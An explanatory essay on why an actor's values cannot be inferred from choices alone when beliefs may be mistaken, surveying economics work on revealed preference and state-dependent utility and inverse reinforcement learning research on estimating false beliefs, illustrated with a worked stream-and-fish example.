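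Other economists worry that any behaviour can be explained by assuming a mistake, and that an economist who overrules people's choices will end up imposing their own values. Kőszegi and Rabin answer that ordinary revealed preference also depends on assumptions that no choice could test. In principle, a person might be happiest if somebody imposed a painful death on her without giving her a choice, yet choose cake over death whenever she could choose. Economists rule this out by common sense, not by observing behaviour. Everyone therefore needs such assumptions, but economists still have to defend each new assumption about a mistake.

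Knowing about a mistake can also change what would be good for the person. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin compare two fair coins. Coin A has just come up heads three times, and coin B is new.

| | Pays on heads / tails | Average payoff | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A, first bet | $120 / $90 | $105.00 | |
| Coin A, second bet | $85 / $120 | $102.50 | Yes |
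| Coin B, first bet | $120 / $89 | $104.50 | Yes |
| Coin B, second bet | $84 / $120 | $102.00 | |

Each bet on coin A is slightly better than the corresponding bet on coin B. But she thinks coin A is due for tails, so she bets on tails, which is the worse bet, and ends up with $2 less on average than she would get from coin B. Given a choice of coins, she might well choose A, but a helper who wanted her to have more money would give her B.

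People can also be wrong about what they will want later. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Giordano and colleagues (2002), who asked people with long-standing heroin addictions how much they would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. The drugs and the money were real. People who weren't craving offered significantly less than people who were, although everyone was choosing for the same future situation and knew from long experience what craving is like. A low offer therefore doesn't show that the person will value the dose any less when the time comes.

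At the stream, the warden could offer the actor a small bet on whether treated fish will still be alive next week. An actor who accepts poor odds on their death reveals the false belief, as long as the actor values the money equally whether the fish live or die.

### Algorithms that estimate what the actor believes

Most people will not stop to place bets on what their actions will do, so several groups have tried to estimate beliefs from ordinary behaviour. Three early attempts are Herman and colleagues (2016), *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), and Reddy and colleagues (2018). All three methods need some knowledge in advance.

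| | What the method estimates | What it must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | Rewards, the real dynamics and the actor's believed dynamics | The features that make up the reward, and, in the experiments, an actor whose beliefs are true |
| Evans and colleagues | Preferences, beliefs about which shops are open, and susceptibility to temptation | A map, the real state of every shop, and a list of possible biases |
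| Reddy and colleagues | The actor's believed dynamics, then rewards on new tasks | The real dynamics and the rewards on the training tasks |

Herman and colleagues gave the actor's consequence model, P_A, its own parameters, separate from those of the real dynamics, P. The logarithm of the probability of a recording then has two parts:

Σ log π(a | s; R, P_A) + Σ log P(s′ | s, a)

The first part covers what the actor did and depends on the reward and the actor's beliefs. The second covers what happened next and depends only on the real world. The algorithm starts with guesses for all the parameters, works out the policy that an actor with those rewards and beliefs would follow, and adjusts the parameters to make the recording more probable. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

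They tested the algorithm on a simulated actor crossing a grid based on a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground but only 0.3 in the forest, so a short cut through the trees was often not worth taking. The actor knew these probabilities, and the researchers set P_A equal to P. This lets the algorithm learn about the forest from the actor's choices as well as from recorded crossings. If the actor keeps walking around the trees, the algorithm can infer that the forest is hard to get through, even if no recording includes a failed attempt.

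The algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than standard maximum causal entropy IRL to predict the actor well, and it also did better on a second map. The paper reports these gains only as curves, without a summary number. But the actor in the experiment had no false beliefs. If the actor had wrongly feared the forest, setting P_A equal to P would have pushed the algorithm towards the same mistake.

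Evans and colleagues allowed false beliefs, but only about the state of the world. Their simulated actor walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The algorithm calculates how probable the observed walk would be for many possible actors, each with its own preferences, beliefs, noise and way of discounting the future.

In one walk, the actor takes a long route past a closed noodle shop to a vegetarian cafe, instead of a shorter route past a donut shop. Perhaps the actor was avoiding temptation, or perhaps they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The algorithm keeps both possibilities open and links the belief to the preference. The walk suggests a strong liking for noodles if the actor was confident that the shop was open, but provides no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed.

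To see whether people reason similarly, Evans and colleagues asked 40 participants to explain this walk and another 31 to explain a different one, in which the actor passes a nearby donut shop and later stops at another branch. They sorted the answers into four main types. People and the model agreed on the three most plausible types for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In a separate experiment, 120 people saw the actor's earlier visits to the cafe and learned that the actor knew which places were open. They favoured temptation as the explanation. People evidently consider false beliefs when the story does not rule them out.

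The paper's clearest contrast with a standard model involves temptation. An actor chooses the donut shop two times out of three. A model without temptation infers that the actor prefers donuts, while the full model gives a 59% probability that the actor prefers the cafe. Of 50 participants, 54% agreed with the full model, with a margin of error of seven points, so the result doesn't rule out an even split. It also doesn't measure how much allowing for false beliefs helps.

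### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

Reddy and colleagues went further by estimating people's false beliefs about what each action does. Their solution resembles the economists' bets. They first watched people do tasks with known goals to learn what those people believed, then used those beliefs to infer what the same people wanted in other tasks.

The warden can do the same if the actor keeps goldfish in a pond at home and clearly wants them to live. At β = 3, an actor who knew that the powder protects fish would put it in the pond on 65% of days, while an actor who thought it was poison would do so on only 14%. If the warden gives the false belief that the powder is poison a prior probability of 10%, ten days without powder in the pond raise that probability to 99.9%. When she returns to her record of the stream, the nine visits with powder make her almost certain that the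 actor wants the fish in the stream dead.

With many states and actions, the algorithm has to find both the believed dynamics P_A and the Q-values that follow from them. Together, these should make the recorded actions probable and satisfy the soft Bellman equation under P_A rather than the real dynamics. The reward is known for each training task, and P_A is the same in all of them. The method assumes that the actor plans nearly optimally given P_A, and that P_A doesn't change during the recordings. It therefore suits someone who has practised with a machine but still misunderstands it, and would be a poor fit for someone who is learning quickly.

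One training task is not enough. If the algorithm is trained only on someone heading for one target, a belief that every action leads straight there can explain all of the person's behavior. Using several targets rules this out, because the same beliefs must account for all the routes. As a second safeguard, the researchers sometimes limited the person's possible mistakes to confusing one action's effect with another's. A person who presses "left" may then expect the result of pressing "down", but not a result that no button can produce.

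The simulated users moved around a 7 × 7 grid with scrambled controls. The estimates became more accurate with more training tasks, and were better when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it varied from place to place. In another simulation, the user believed that objects stop as soon as nobody pushes them, and the algorithm recovered this belief.

To test reward learning, Reddy and colleagues trained a policy on each inferred reward function and measured how much true reward it earned. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users understood the controls, was ineffective, but IRL with the estimated beliefs recovered accurate rewards. The researchers also tried a variant of the method by Herman and colleagues that estimated rewards and false beliefs together, without known goals. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, because the same behaviour can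 fit many combinations of beliefs and rewards. As with the earlier method, the paper reports the size of these gains only in a graph.

They then tested 12 people on *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The algorithm compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that the players' actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower game. A computer assistant used the slower version to work out where a player expected each button press to take the craft, and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game.

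With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between actions more quickly, at 84 per minute instead of 18.

This shows that the estimated dynamics were useful, but it is weaker evidence that players held those beliefs. A player with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with. The assistant can help in either case, but a player who knows the physics and can't keep up needs a slower game, while a player with a false belief might only need an explanation. The human experiment also did not test whether the method infers people's rewards correctly, and the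 evidence for that comes from the simulated users.

### Newer methods

Actors can also go wrong by leaving something out of their plans. Banerjee and colleagues, whose drivers overlooked ice, call their 2025 method *attention-aware inverse planning*. They assume that a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road, which contains only some of the objects on it, and acts as if the others weren't there. A picture is more likely if it leads to good driving, contains few objects, and fits the driver's habits of attention. Given a recording of someone driving, the algorithm looks for the habits that make the recording most probable, summing its probability over all the pictures the driver might have had.

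With 1,000 simulated drivers, the method could estimate their habits of attention to ice and traffic cones well, but it was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car was so bad that nearly all the drivers watched for parked cars, whatever their habits. Their behaviour was therefore least informative about a bias when acting on it would have had the worst consequences.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard IRL could explain a driver's behaviour without modelling attention. They gave it 100 recordings of a driver who tended to ignore ice, together with the true reward function, and let it add a bonus for driving over ice. Even the best fit was poor. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the IRL policy mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. In this case, no bonus within the range IRL could consider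 would reproduce the behaviour of a driver who hadn't noticed the ice.

The method also worked on ten traffic scenes from real roads, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate a driver's habits. But the drivers were again simulated, each kept the same mental picture of the road throughout a scene, and the algorithm was given the reward they were pursuing. The method can identify what a driver overlooks when that reward is known, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both together to future work.

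Other recent methods treat beliefs as hidden variables in different settings. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) infers the beliefs of characters in short stories without examples labelled with the correct belief, and often predicts their actions as well as or better than rival methods. However, the stories involve a single step and only a few possible beliefs, and predicting a character's actions is easier than inferring their values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the idea to people who rate an AI system and may be wrong about what it did.

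Sometimes the observer can correct the actor and watch again. *Robots That Know What to Ask* does something like this with people who neglect part of a task when they demonstrate it. The robot draws their attention to what they neglected and asks for more demonstrations. It then assumes that the two sets of demonstrations differ in how reliably they reflect each feature, but that the person wants the same thing in both. The warden could tell the actor what the powder does. If the actor believes her and wants the fish dead, use of the powder should fall from 86% of visits to 35%. An actor who knew what the powder did all along and wanted to protect the fish would keep using it on 65% of visits.

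## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from values

Telling the actor what the powder does gives the warden something she could not get by watching for longer. Under softmax choice, the log-odds of spreading the powder are βΔu, where Δ is the effect that the actor believes in. Decisiveness, belief and value influence behaviour only through that product, so actors with opposite values can behave identically:

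| Actor | β | Δ | u | Visits with powder | After learning that Δ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant poisoner | 1 | +0.6 | +1 | 64.6% | 45% |
| Lukewarm poisoner | 3 | +0.6 | +0.33 | 64.6% | 45% |
| Decisive protector | 3 | −0.2 | −1 | 64.6% | 65% |
| Hesitant protector | 1 | −0.6 | −1 | 64.6% | 55% |

All four have βΔu = 0.6, so any record of visits is equally probable for each. By Bayes's rule, the odds between them therefore stay the same as in the prior. Someone who thought a hesitant poisoner twice as likely as a decisive protector before the first visit should still think so after ten thousand visits.

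As the last column shows, the four actors would respond differently to the truth about the powder. A helper who gave all of them what the poisoners want would fail the protectors badly.

### Measuring beliefs with bets

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to separate beliefs from values using carefully designed choices in *Truth and Probability* (1926). The first step is to find an event that the person doesn't care about in itself and thinks equally likely to happen or not. A coin toss will usually do. If someone would rather win a holiday than a book, but doesn't mind which side of the coin wins the holiday and which wins the book, they must think the two sides equally likely.

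Bets on the coin then measure how much the actor values each prize. If a guaranteed prize is as attractive as a coin toss between the holiday and nothing, it is worth half as much as the holiday. Once the prizes have values, bets on other events measure beliefs. If the actor finds a guaranteed prize worth 0.9 times as much as the holiday as attractive as a bet that wins the holiday if treated fish die, the actor must think that treated fish die with probability 0.9. Wanting the fish dead doesn't affect this measurement, because the actor's choice between the two options doesn't change whether they die.

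Leonard Savage turned the idea into a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He considers a person who ranks all possible acts, where an act specifies a consequence for each state of the world. If the ranking obeys certain axioms, it fits expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities and one scale of utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Under one axiom, for example, when two acts have the same consequence in some state, that consequence does not affect which act the person prefers.

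Savage's uniqueness result is consistent with the table of four actors because his person makes far more choices than the actor at the stream, including choices between bets on whether the fish die. The result also assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state, and these choices cannot test that assumption.

In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann illustrated the difficulty with roughly this example. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation. He would rather have $100 if she survives than $100 if a fair coin lands heads. On Savage's premise, he must think she has a better than even chance. But he may think her chance is exactly even and value $100 only half as much without her. If the money is worth 2 to him with her and 1 without her, the bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the bet on the coin is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. A man who thinks she has a two in three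 chance, and values money equally either way, would rank the bets the same way.

Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. In symbols, for any positive numbers k(s):

p(s) · u(s, c) = [p(s) · k(s)] · [u(s, c) / k(s)]

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(s, c) is the utility of consequence c in that state. Once the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, they and the new utilities together fit every choice as well as the old ones did. Δ and u trade off in the same way at the stream.

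A defender of Savage could describe the consequences more fully, as "$100 with his wife alive" and "$100 after her death", and give each its own utility. But Savage's theorem needs a ranking of all acts, including every way of assigning consequences to states. The husband would have to rank an act that gives him "$100 with his wife alive" in the state where she dies. People can perhaps say how they would rank such an act, but nobody can observe them choosing it.

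Even a unique answer may reveal little about what is going on inside the actor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of theorem may assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts completely at random. These beliefs describe the agent's choices but don't show whether it has learned anything about the world.

### Beliefs and preferences in records of behaviour

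Economists who study how people buy cars or choose careers seldom have such bets. They have records of what people did in various states and want to know which combination of rewards, beliefs and discounting produced those choices. Rawat and Rust report that Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that more than one combination can fit the same records unless further restrictions are imposed.

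Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With two states and two actions, a policy contains only two free numbers, one probability for each state. A reward function contains four, beliefs about transitions contain another four, and the discount factor is one more. Even those two numbers reveal only differences between options:

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = β · (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

Knowing the actor's beliefs and discount factor would still not determine the rewards. Rawat and Rust give a reward function that always fits the actor's choices perfectly, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), with β = 1. At the stream, it assigns −0.44 to spreading the powder and −1.04 to leaving it in the bag. The difference of 0.6 matches the observed choices, but an actor with these rewards would like spreading powder for its own sake and have no interest in fish.

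Many other reward functions fit too. For any function h of the state, the observer can replace r(s, a) with:

r(s, a) + γ · Σ h(s′) · P(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

This leaves behaviour unchanged under P, the original transition function. Ng and colleagues called it *potential-based reward shaping* in 1999. Roughly, it moves the credit for an outcome to the actions that tend to lead there. The difference shows up in behaviour when those actions start leading to other outcomes. Suppose the actor learns that the bag now contains harmless chalk. A decisive protector (β = 3) would use it half the time, at random, while someone with the same β who values the spreading itself at 0.2 would still use it 65% of the time.

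Economists usually get a single answer by adding assumptions. They fix the beliefs by assuming rational expectations. To fix the rewards, they assume the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, for example that leaving the powder in the bag is worth nothing. The number of unknown rewards then equals the number of free values in the policy, so they can solve for the rewards exactly. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor fits the behaviour as well as one with the right anchor but gets the rewards wrong.

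The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), whom Rawat and Rust cite, found important classes of predictions that are the same whichever matching explanation the economist adopts. An observer can predict next week's powder use without knowing what the actor wants, as long as the powder and the actor's beliefs stay the same.

### Whether simplicity settles it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not help an observer infer a person's values from their actions. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's complete policy, and only has to split the policy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns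 a reward function into behaviour. False beliefs belong to the planner, along with biases, forgetfulness and poor planning.

Their first result puts no restriction on the planner and has a one-line proof. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy, so the policy doesn't rule out any reward function. A related result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) shows that, whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, the person might have a reward function for which the machine incurs at least half the maximum possible loss.

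That isn't very surprising, since the planner could be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a preference for simple explanations, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function. They identify three explanations that a program can build from the policy with very little extra code:

| Planner | Reward function | At the stream |
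|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the rewards | Zero everywhere | The actor wants nothing and spreads powder anyway |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the policy does, 0 for anything else | The actor wants only to do what the actor does |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the policy does, 0 for anything else | The actor always does what the actor hates most |

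Every explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. These three come close to that limit. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a reasonable explanation to be longer, because it also has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. A later essay, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour, so the extra information has to come from another source.

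They also show that favouring simpler explanations does not distinguish a reasonable explanation from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives the same behaviour and takes hardly any extra code. In the notation of the stream example, β · Δ · u = (−β) · Δ · (−u). A decisive protector with β = 3, Δ = −0.2 and u = −1 therefore behaves the same as someone with β = −3, Δ = −0.2 and u = +1, who wants the fish dead, knows that the powder saves them, and reliably acts against that goal.

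The argument is only partly formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that defining these is an open problem.

A critic could also object that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and it is easy to invent a "law" that lists everything that happens and needs no starting conditions. An explanation can also contain more information without being longer. A short program can generate a long record, and for all the argument shows, the true account of someone's beliefs and wants could be the shortest way to generate their behaviour.

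This objection has some force against the claim that reasonable explanations are longer, but less against the reversed explanation, which takes about as much code as the original even if the original is the shortest possible. The comparison with physics also overlooks a difference in purpose. Anyone who only wants to predict behaviour can use whichever program predicts it best, without deciding which part of the program is the reward. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that people who attribute preferences in order to satisfy them are doing something other than predicting. Two explanations that predict the same behaviour can require them to help in opposite ways.

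Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. Some of these are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone would dispute that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and this assumption requires β > 0, which rules out the double who always does the wrong thing. But it doesn't distinguish the hesitant poisoner from the decisive protector, since both have a positive β. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know something about what this particular actor believes or how decisive they are.

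### Recovering beliefs from known goals

An observer who knows an actor's beliefs can infer their goals from their choices, and an observer who knows the goals can infer the beliefs. Richens and colleagues study agents that can carry out instructions with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. They prove that if an agent is good enough at this, its choices alone determine the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. Their algorithm repeatedly gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which of the two it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down a transition probability.

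The warden could try something similar with ten ponds and an actor who cares only about winning a cash prize. Before treating all ten ponds, the actor chooses which outcome will win the prize: more than k ponds lose their fish, or at most k do. Someone who believes each treated pond loses its fish with probability 0.9 will choose "more than k" when k is 8 or less, and switch to "at most k" at 9. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1 will switch at 1.

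In the theorem, n is the number of steps that the agent can chain together, and δ is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. An agent with δ = 0.1 achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best agent would. The error in the estimate of a probability P is then at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11 when n = 50 and 0.01 when n = 5,000. Richens and colleagues also prove that one cannot derive useful bounds on the probabilities from the choices of an agent that considers only the next step. They also tested a version of the algorithm on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

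The algorithm recovers the real probabilities because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. An actor who mistakes a fish medicine for poison doesn't meet that condition. But Richens and colleagues add that the proof also works if the agent is competent according to its own model of the world, in which case the algorithm recovers that model, including its mistakes.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt using the example of an agent that wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. A hidden factor determines which treatment can work. An experimenter sets the factor to favour treatment A with probability α, tells the agent α, and finds the value of α at which the agent switches from B to A. Suppose the agent believes that A cures with probability a when the factor favours A, and that B cures with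 probability b when the factor favours B. At the switch, αa = (1 − α)b. If the agent switches at α = 0.25, it must believe that a is three times b.

This works because the experimenter knows that the agent values all cures equally. If cures from A leave the patient weaker, the agent may value cures from A at u_A and cures from B at u_B. The switch at 0.25 then shows only that a · u_A is three times b · u_B, and the experimenter again cannot separate belief from value in each product. Levine concludes more generally that, without further assumptions, no one can recover an agent's goal and its model of the world together from behaviour alone, even in principle.

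In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover a world model from an artificial agent's Q-values. Their method, *P-learning*, takes the rewards, the policy and the Q-values, and adjusts the transition probabilities until the Bellman equation holds. Each goal the agent has trained on adds an equation for the same unknown probabilities.

The number of goals needed to recover a world model depends on the environment. If an action always has the same result in a given state, one goal is usually enough. If results are random, there must in general be at least as many goals as states. With too few, several world models fit, and the one that P-learning finds depends on where it starts. For example, an agent in a maze that has learned only how far each square is from the exit may not distinguish between two squares at the same distance. In three versions of a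 small maze called FourRooms, each with more random movement than the last, 1, 4 and 20 goals were enough for nearly perfect recovery.

P-learning also requires the agent's Q-values and rewards, which an observer of people doesn't have. A researcher can read Q-values from a program but not from a person. The rewards are needed because the same Q-value can fit different beliefs. Suppose spreading the powder is the last step of a plan, living fish are worth nothing to the agent, and its Q-value for spreading is 0.9. The agent then believes that treated fish die with probability 0.9 if dead fish are worth 1 to it, or 0.45 if they are worth 2.

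Combining the two kinds of inference doesn't remove the ambiguity, because each assumes what the other is meant to infer. If an actor has log-odds of 0.6 and β = 1, an observer who guesses that u = +1 will infer that the actor believes Δ = +0.6, and inferring the value from that belief gives u = +1 again. Starting from u = −1 gives Δ = −0.6, which leads back to u = −1, so the procedure confirms either guess. Reddy and colleagues avoided this circularity by starting with tasks whose goals they knew, and the algorithms that estimate beliefs and rewards together also depend on something known in advance.

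### Asking people what they expect

The simplest way to learn what an actor expects is to ask. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that choices are often consistent with many combinations of expectations and preferences, so economists should measure expectations directly instead of assuming them. Economists had long distrusted people's own reports of their expectations and preferred to study what people do. Manski reviewed surveys that asked people for the percentage chance of events in their own lives, such as losing a job, and concluded that most people can give informative answers.

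In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A proposer who offers half may care about fairness, or may be selfish and expect the responder to reject anything less. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) had a large sample of Dutch people play the game, and asked proposers how likely they thought responders were to accept. A model that used these answers predicted choices, including ones it had not been fitted to, much better than a model that assumed rational expectations. This is good evidence that the answers contain information that the choices alone do not.

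At the stream, one question could be enough to find out whether the actor wants the fish dead. If the actor uses the powder on most visits and says it makes the fish more likely to die, then u is positive, provided that β is too. The size of u is harder to find because people tend to round percentages to the nearest 5 or 10. Someone who thinks the powder lowers the risk from 30% to 28% may well answer "30%" for the risk both with and without it. The reported effect is then zero, and no value of u could explain why the actor keeps using the powder.

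People may also lie about what they expect. A poisoner has a reason to tell the warden that the powder is good for fish. Proposers in a game have less reason to lie, so stated expectations are probably most useful when the actor has nothing to gain by misleading the observer.

### Watching the same person in different environments

An observer who cannot ask the actor what it expects cannot separate its beliefs from its values by watching it at more streams. Suppose the actor visits several streams, with a different powder available at each, and values fish equally everywhere. The observer learns one number from each stream, the log-odds of using that powder, but each powder also adds an unknown, the effect the actor expects it to have. With n streams, the observer has n numbers and n + 1 unknowns, because βu is unknown too.

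The observer can separate beliefs from values by knowing what the actor believes at just one of the streams. Suppose the poison at one stream is clearly labelled as raising the fish's chance of dying by 0.6, and the observer sees the actor read the label. The hesitant poisoner would use it on 65% of visits and the decisive protector on 14%. The observer can work out βu from the choices at that stream, and then use the log-odds at every other stream to work out the effect that the actor expects there.

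Published results on inferring rewards from several environments assume that the actor knows the effects of its actions in each one. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the conditions for this result, which are that the actor follows the maximum causal entropy model and that the reward depends only on the state and the action. A change of environment, such as switching to chalk, separates people who value the fish from people who value the spreading, but only if they know that they are spreading chalk.

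The algorithm by Villin and colleagues first has the expert demonstrate the task in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it keeps choosing the environment that should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the estimated reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations, and that this rate does not depend on the number of available environments.

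The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the expert must choose optimally for each environment's true dynamics, with a known amount of randomness. If the assumed amount is wrong, the guarantee gains an error term that grows with the expert's suboptimality. Villin and colleagues suggest that a robotics laboratory could easily change an object's weight or friction between demonstrations. But a human expert who didn't notice the change would act as if the object were unchanged, and the algorithm would attribute the resulting clumsiness to what the expert wants.

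### Allowing for doubt about the powder

Even if the observer at the stream has only one environment and nobody to ask, a little doubt about what the powder does can greatly change the observer's conclusion. An observer who was certain that the powder was poison saw it used on 13 of 20 visits and became 99.96% sure that the actor wanted the fish dead. Now suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the powder protects the fish (Δ = −0.2), and assumes that the actor knows what it does. The prior probability that the actor wants the fish dead is still 5%, and β is still 3.

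| What the powder does | What the actor wants | Prior | Expected visits with powder | After 13 of 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons fish | Fish dead | 4% | 86% | 1.4% |
| Poisons fish | Fish alive | 76% | 14% | Less than 0.001% |
| Protects fish | Fish dead | 1% | 35% | 0.1% |
| Protects fish | Fish alive | 19% | 65% | 98.5% |

The probability that the actor wants the fish dead falls to 1.5%. An observer who began with 1% doubt about the powder would end up at 26%, still far from near-certainty. The result also depends on the prior about the actor. Starting with 20% doubt about the powder and even odds that the actor wants the fish dead, the observer would end up at 23%.

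The observer is also now 98.6% sure that the powder protects fish, without having tested it. This assumes the actor knows whether it does. If the actor could be wrong, the same calculation would make the observer 98.6% sure only that the actor believes the powder protects fish, and the fish might still be in danger.

The observer can draw these conclusions from a single stream because β is fixed at 3. With that β, poisoners use the powder on 86% of visits and protectors on 65%, so the observed frequency favours the protectors. A poisoner with β = 1 would also use it on 65% of visits. The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions about β, and then for a record ten times as long and the same proportion of visits with powder.

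| Assumed β | Actor wants the fish dead, after 13 of 20 visits | After 130 of 200 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | Practically 0% |
| 1 | 22% | 93% |
| 1 or 3, equally likely | 12% | 17% |

If β is fixed, the observer eventually becomes certain, but the value chosen for β determines which of two opposite conclusions it reaches. When β is uncertain, the probability stays near 17% for any longer record with this frequency, because a poisoner with β = 1 and a protector with β = 3 fit the data equally well.

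If the two possible effects were equally strong, fixing β would not be enough, because poisoners and protectors would behave alike. The calculation also fixes the size of u at 1. If u could take any size, the lukewarm poisoner, with β = 3 and u = 0.33, would fit the record as well as the protector does.

An observer might try to measure β elsewhere, for example by offering the actor many choices between two sums of money. Those choices would show how strongly the actor responds to a pound. To apply that result at the stream, the observer would also need to know how many pounds the fish's life or death is worth to the actor, which is part of what the observer wanted to find out.

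## How far a small error about effects can move the inferred values

An observer who asks the actor about the powder, or watches them read its label, may learn roughly what they believe, but rarely exactly. With a single outcome this needn't matter much: by the ratio formula, if the actor believes the effect is 0.60 and the observer thinks they believe it is 0.61, the inferred value is about 2% too small. Longer tasks allow much richer reward functions, and for these Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that no error about effects is small enough to guarantee a good answer. Their theorem covers the worst case, so how much it matters in practice depends on what the actor might plausibly want.

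### Preferences that cancel out

The reward function r(s, a) depends on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate also let it depend on the next state, as R(s, a, s′), so the same action can earn different rewards depending on which state follows. The actor has to choose before knowing the next state, so only the average reward over the possible next states affects the choice.

Suppose the actor throws the powder into the air, and the wind carries it to the east bank or the west bank with equal chance. The actor values this at +100 if the powder lands on the east bank and −100 if it lands on the west. The average is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, so this actor has no more reason to throw powder than someone who doesn't care where it lands. If the wind shifts slightly and the chance of the east bank rises to 0.51, throwing is worth 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2. For someone with the opposite preference,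 it is worth −2. With β = 3, and no other reason to throw powder or not, actors who know about the wind behave as follows:

| Chance of the east bank | Prefers east (+100/−100) | Prefers west (−100/+100) | Doesn't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Throws 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50% |

Two reward functions differ by *S′-redistribution* if they give every action the same average reward in every state:

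Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′)

An S′-redistribution moves reward from some next states (S′) to others without changing the average. The reward for a transition that never happens can change by any amount, as Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The average depends on the transition function P, so a redistribution that makes no difference under one transition function can make a large difference under another.

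### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Subtracting an inferred reward function from the true one doesn't work as a measure of how close they are. If the inferred rewards are all double the true ones, the difference can be large even though every decision stays the same. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 differ very little but can lead to opposite decisions.

Skalse and Abate therefore use the *STARC distance*, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. They had proved in 2023 that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change are enough to turn one into the other: potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution, and multiplication by a positive number. The STARC distance removes these differences before comparing anything:

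1. Among all the reward functions that differ from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution, take the smallest. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared rewards.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that its size becomes 1. (If it is zero, leave it at zero.)
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

If s(R) is the outcome of the first two steps, then:

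d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance ranges from 0 to 1. When both reward functions express some preference, it depends only on the angle between them after these steps.

| STARC distance | Angle | Ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | The same |
| 0.5 | 60° | Substantially different |
| 0.71 | 90° | Unrelated |
| 1 | 180° | Exactly opposite |

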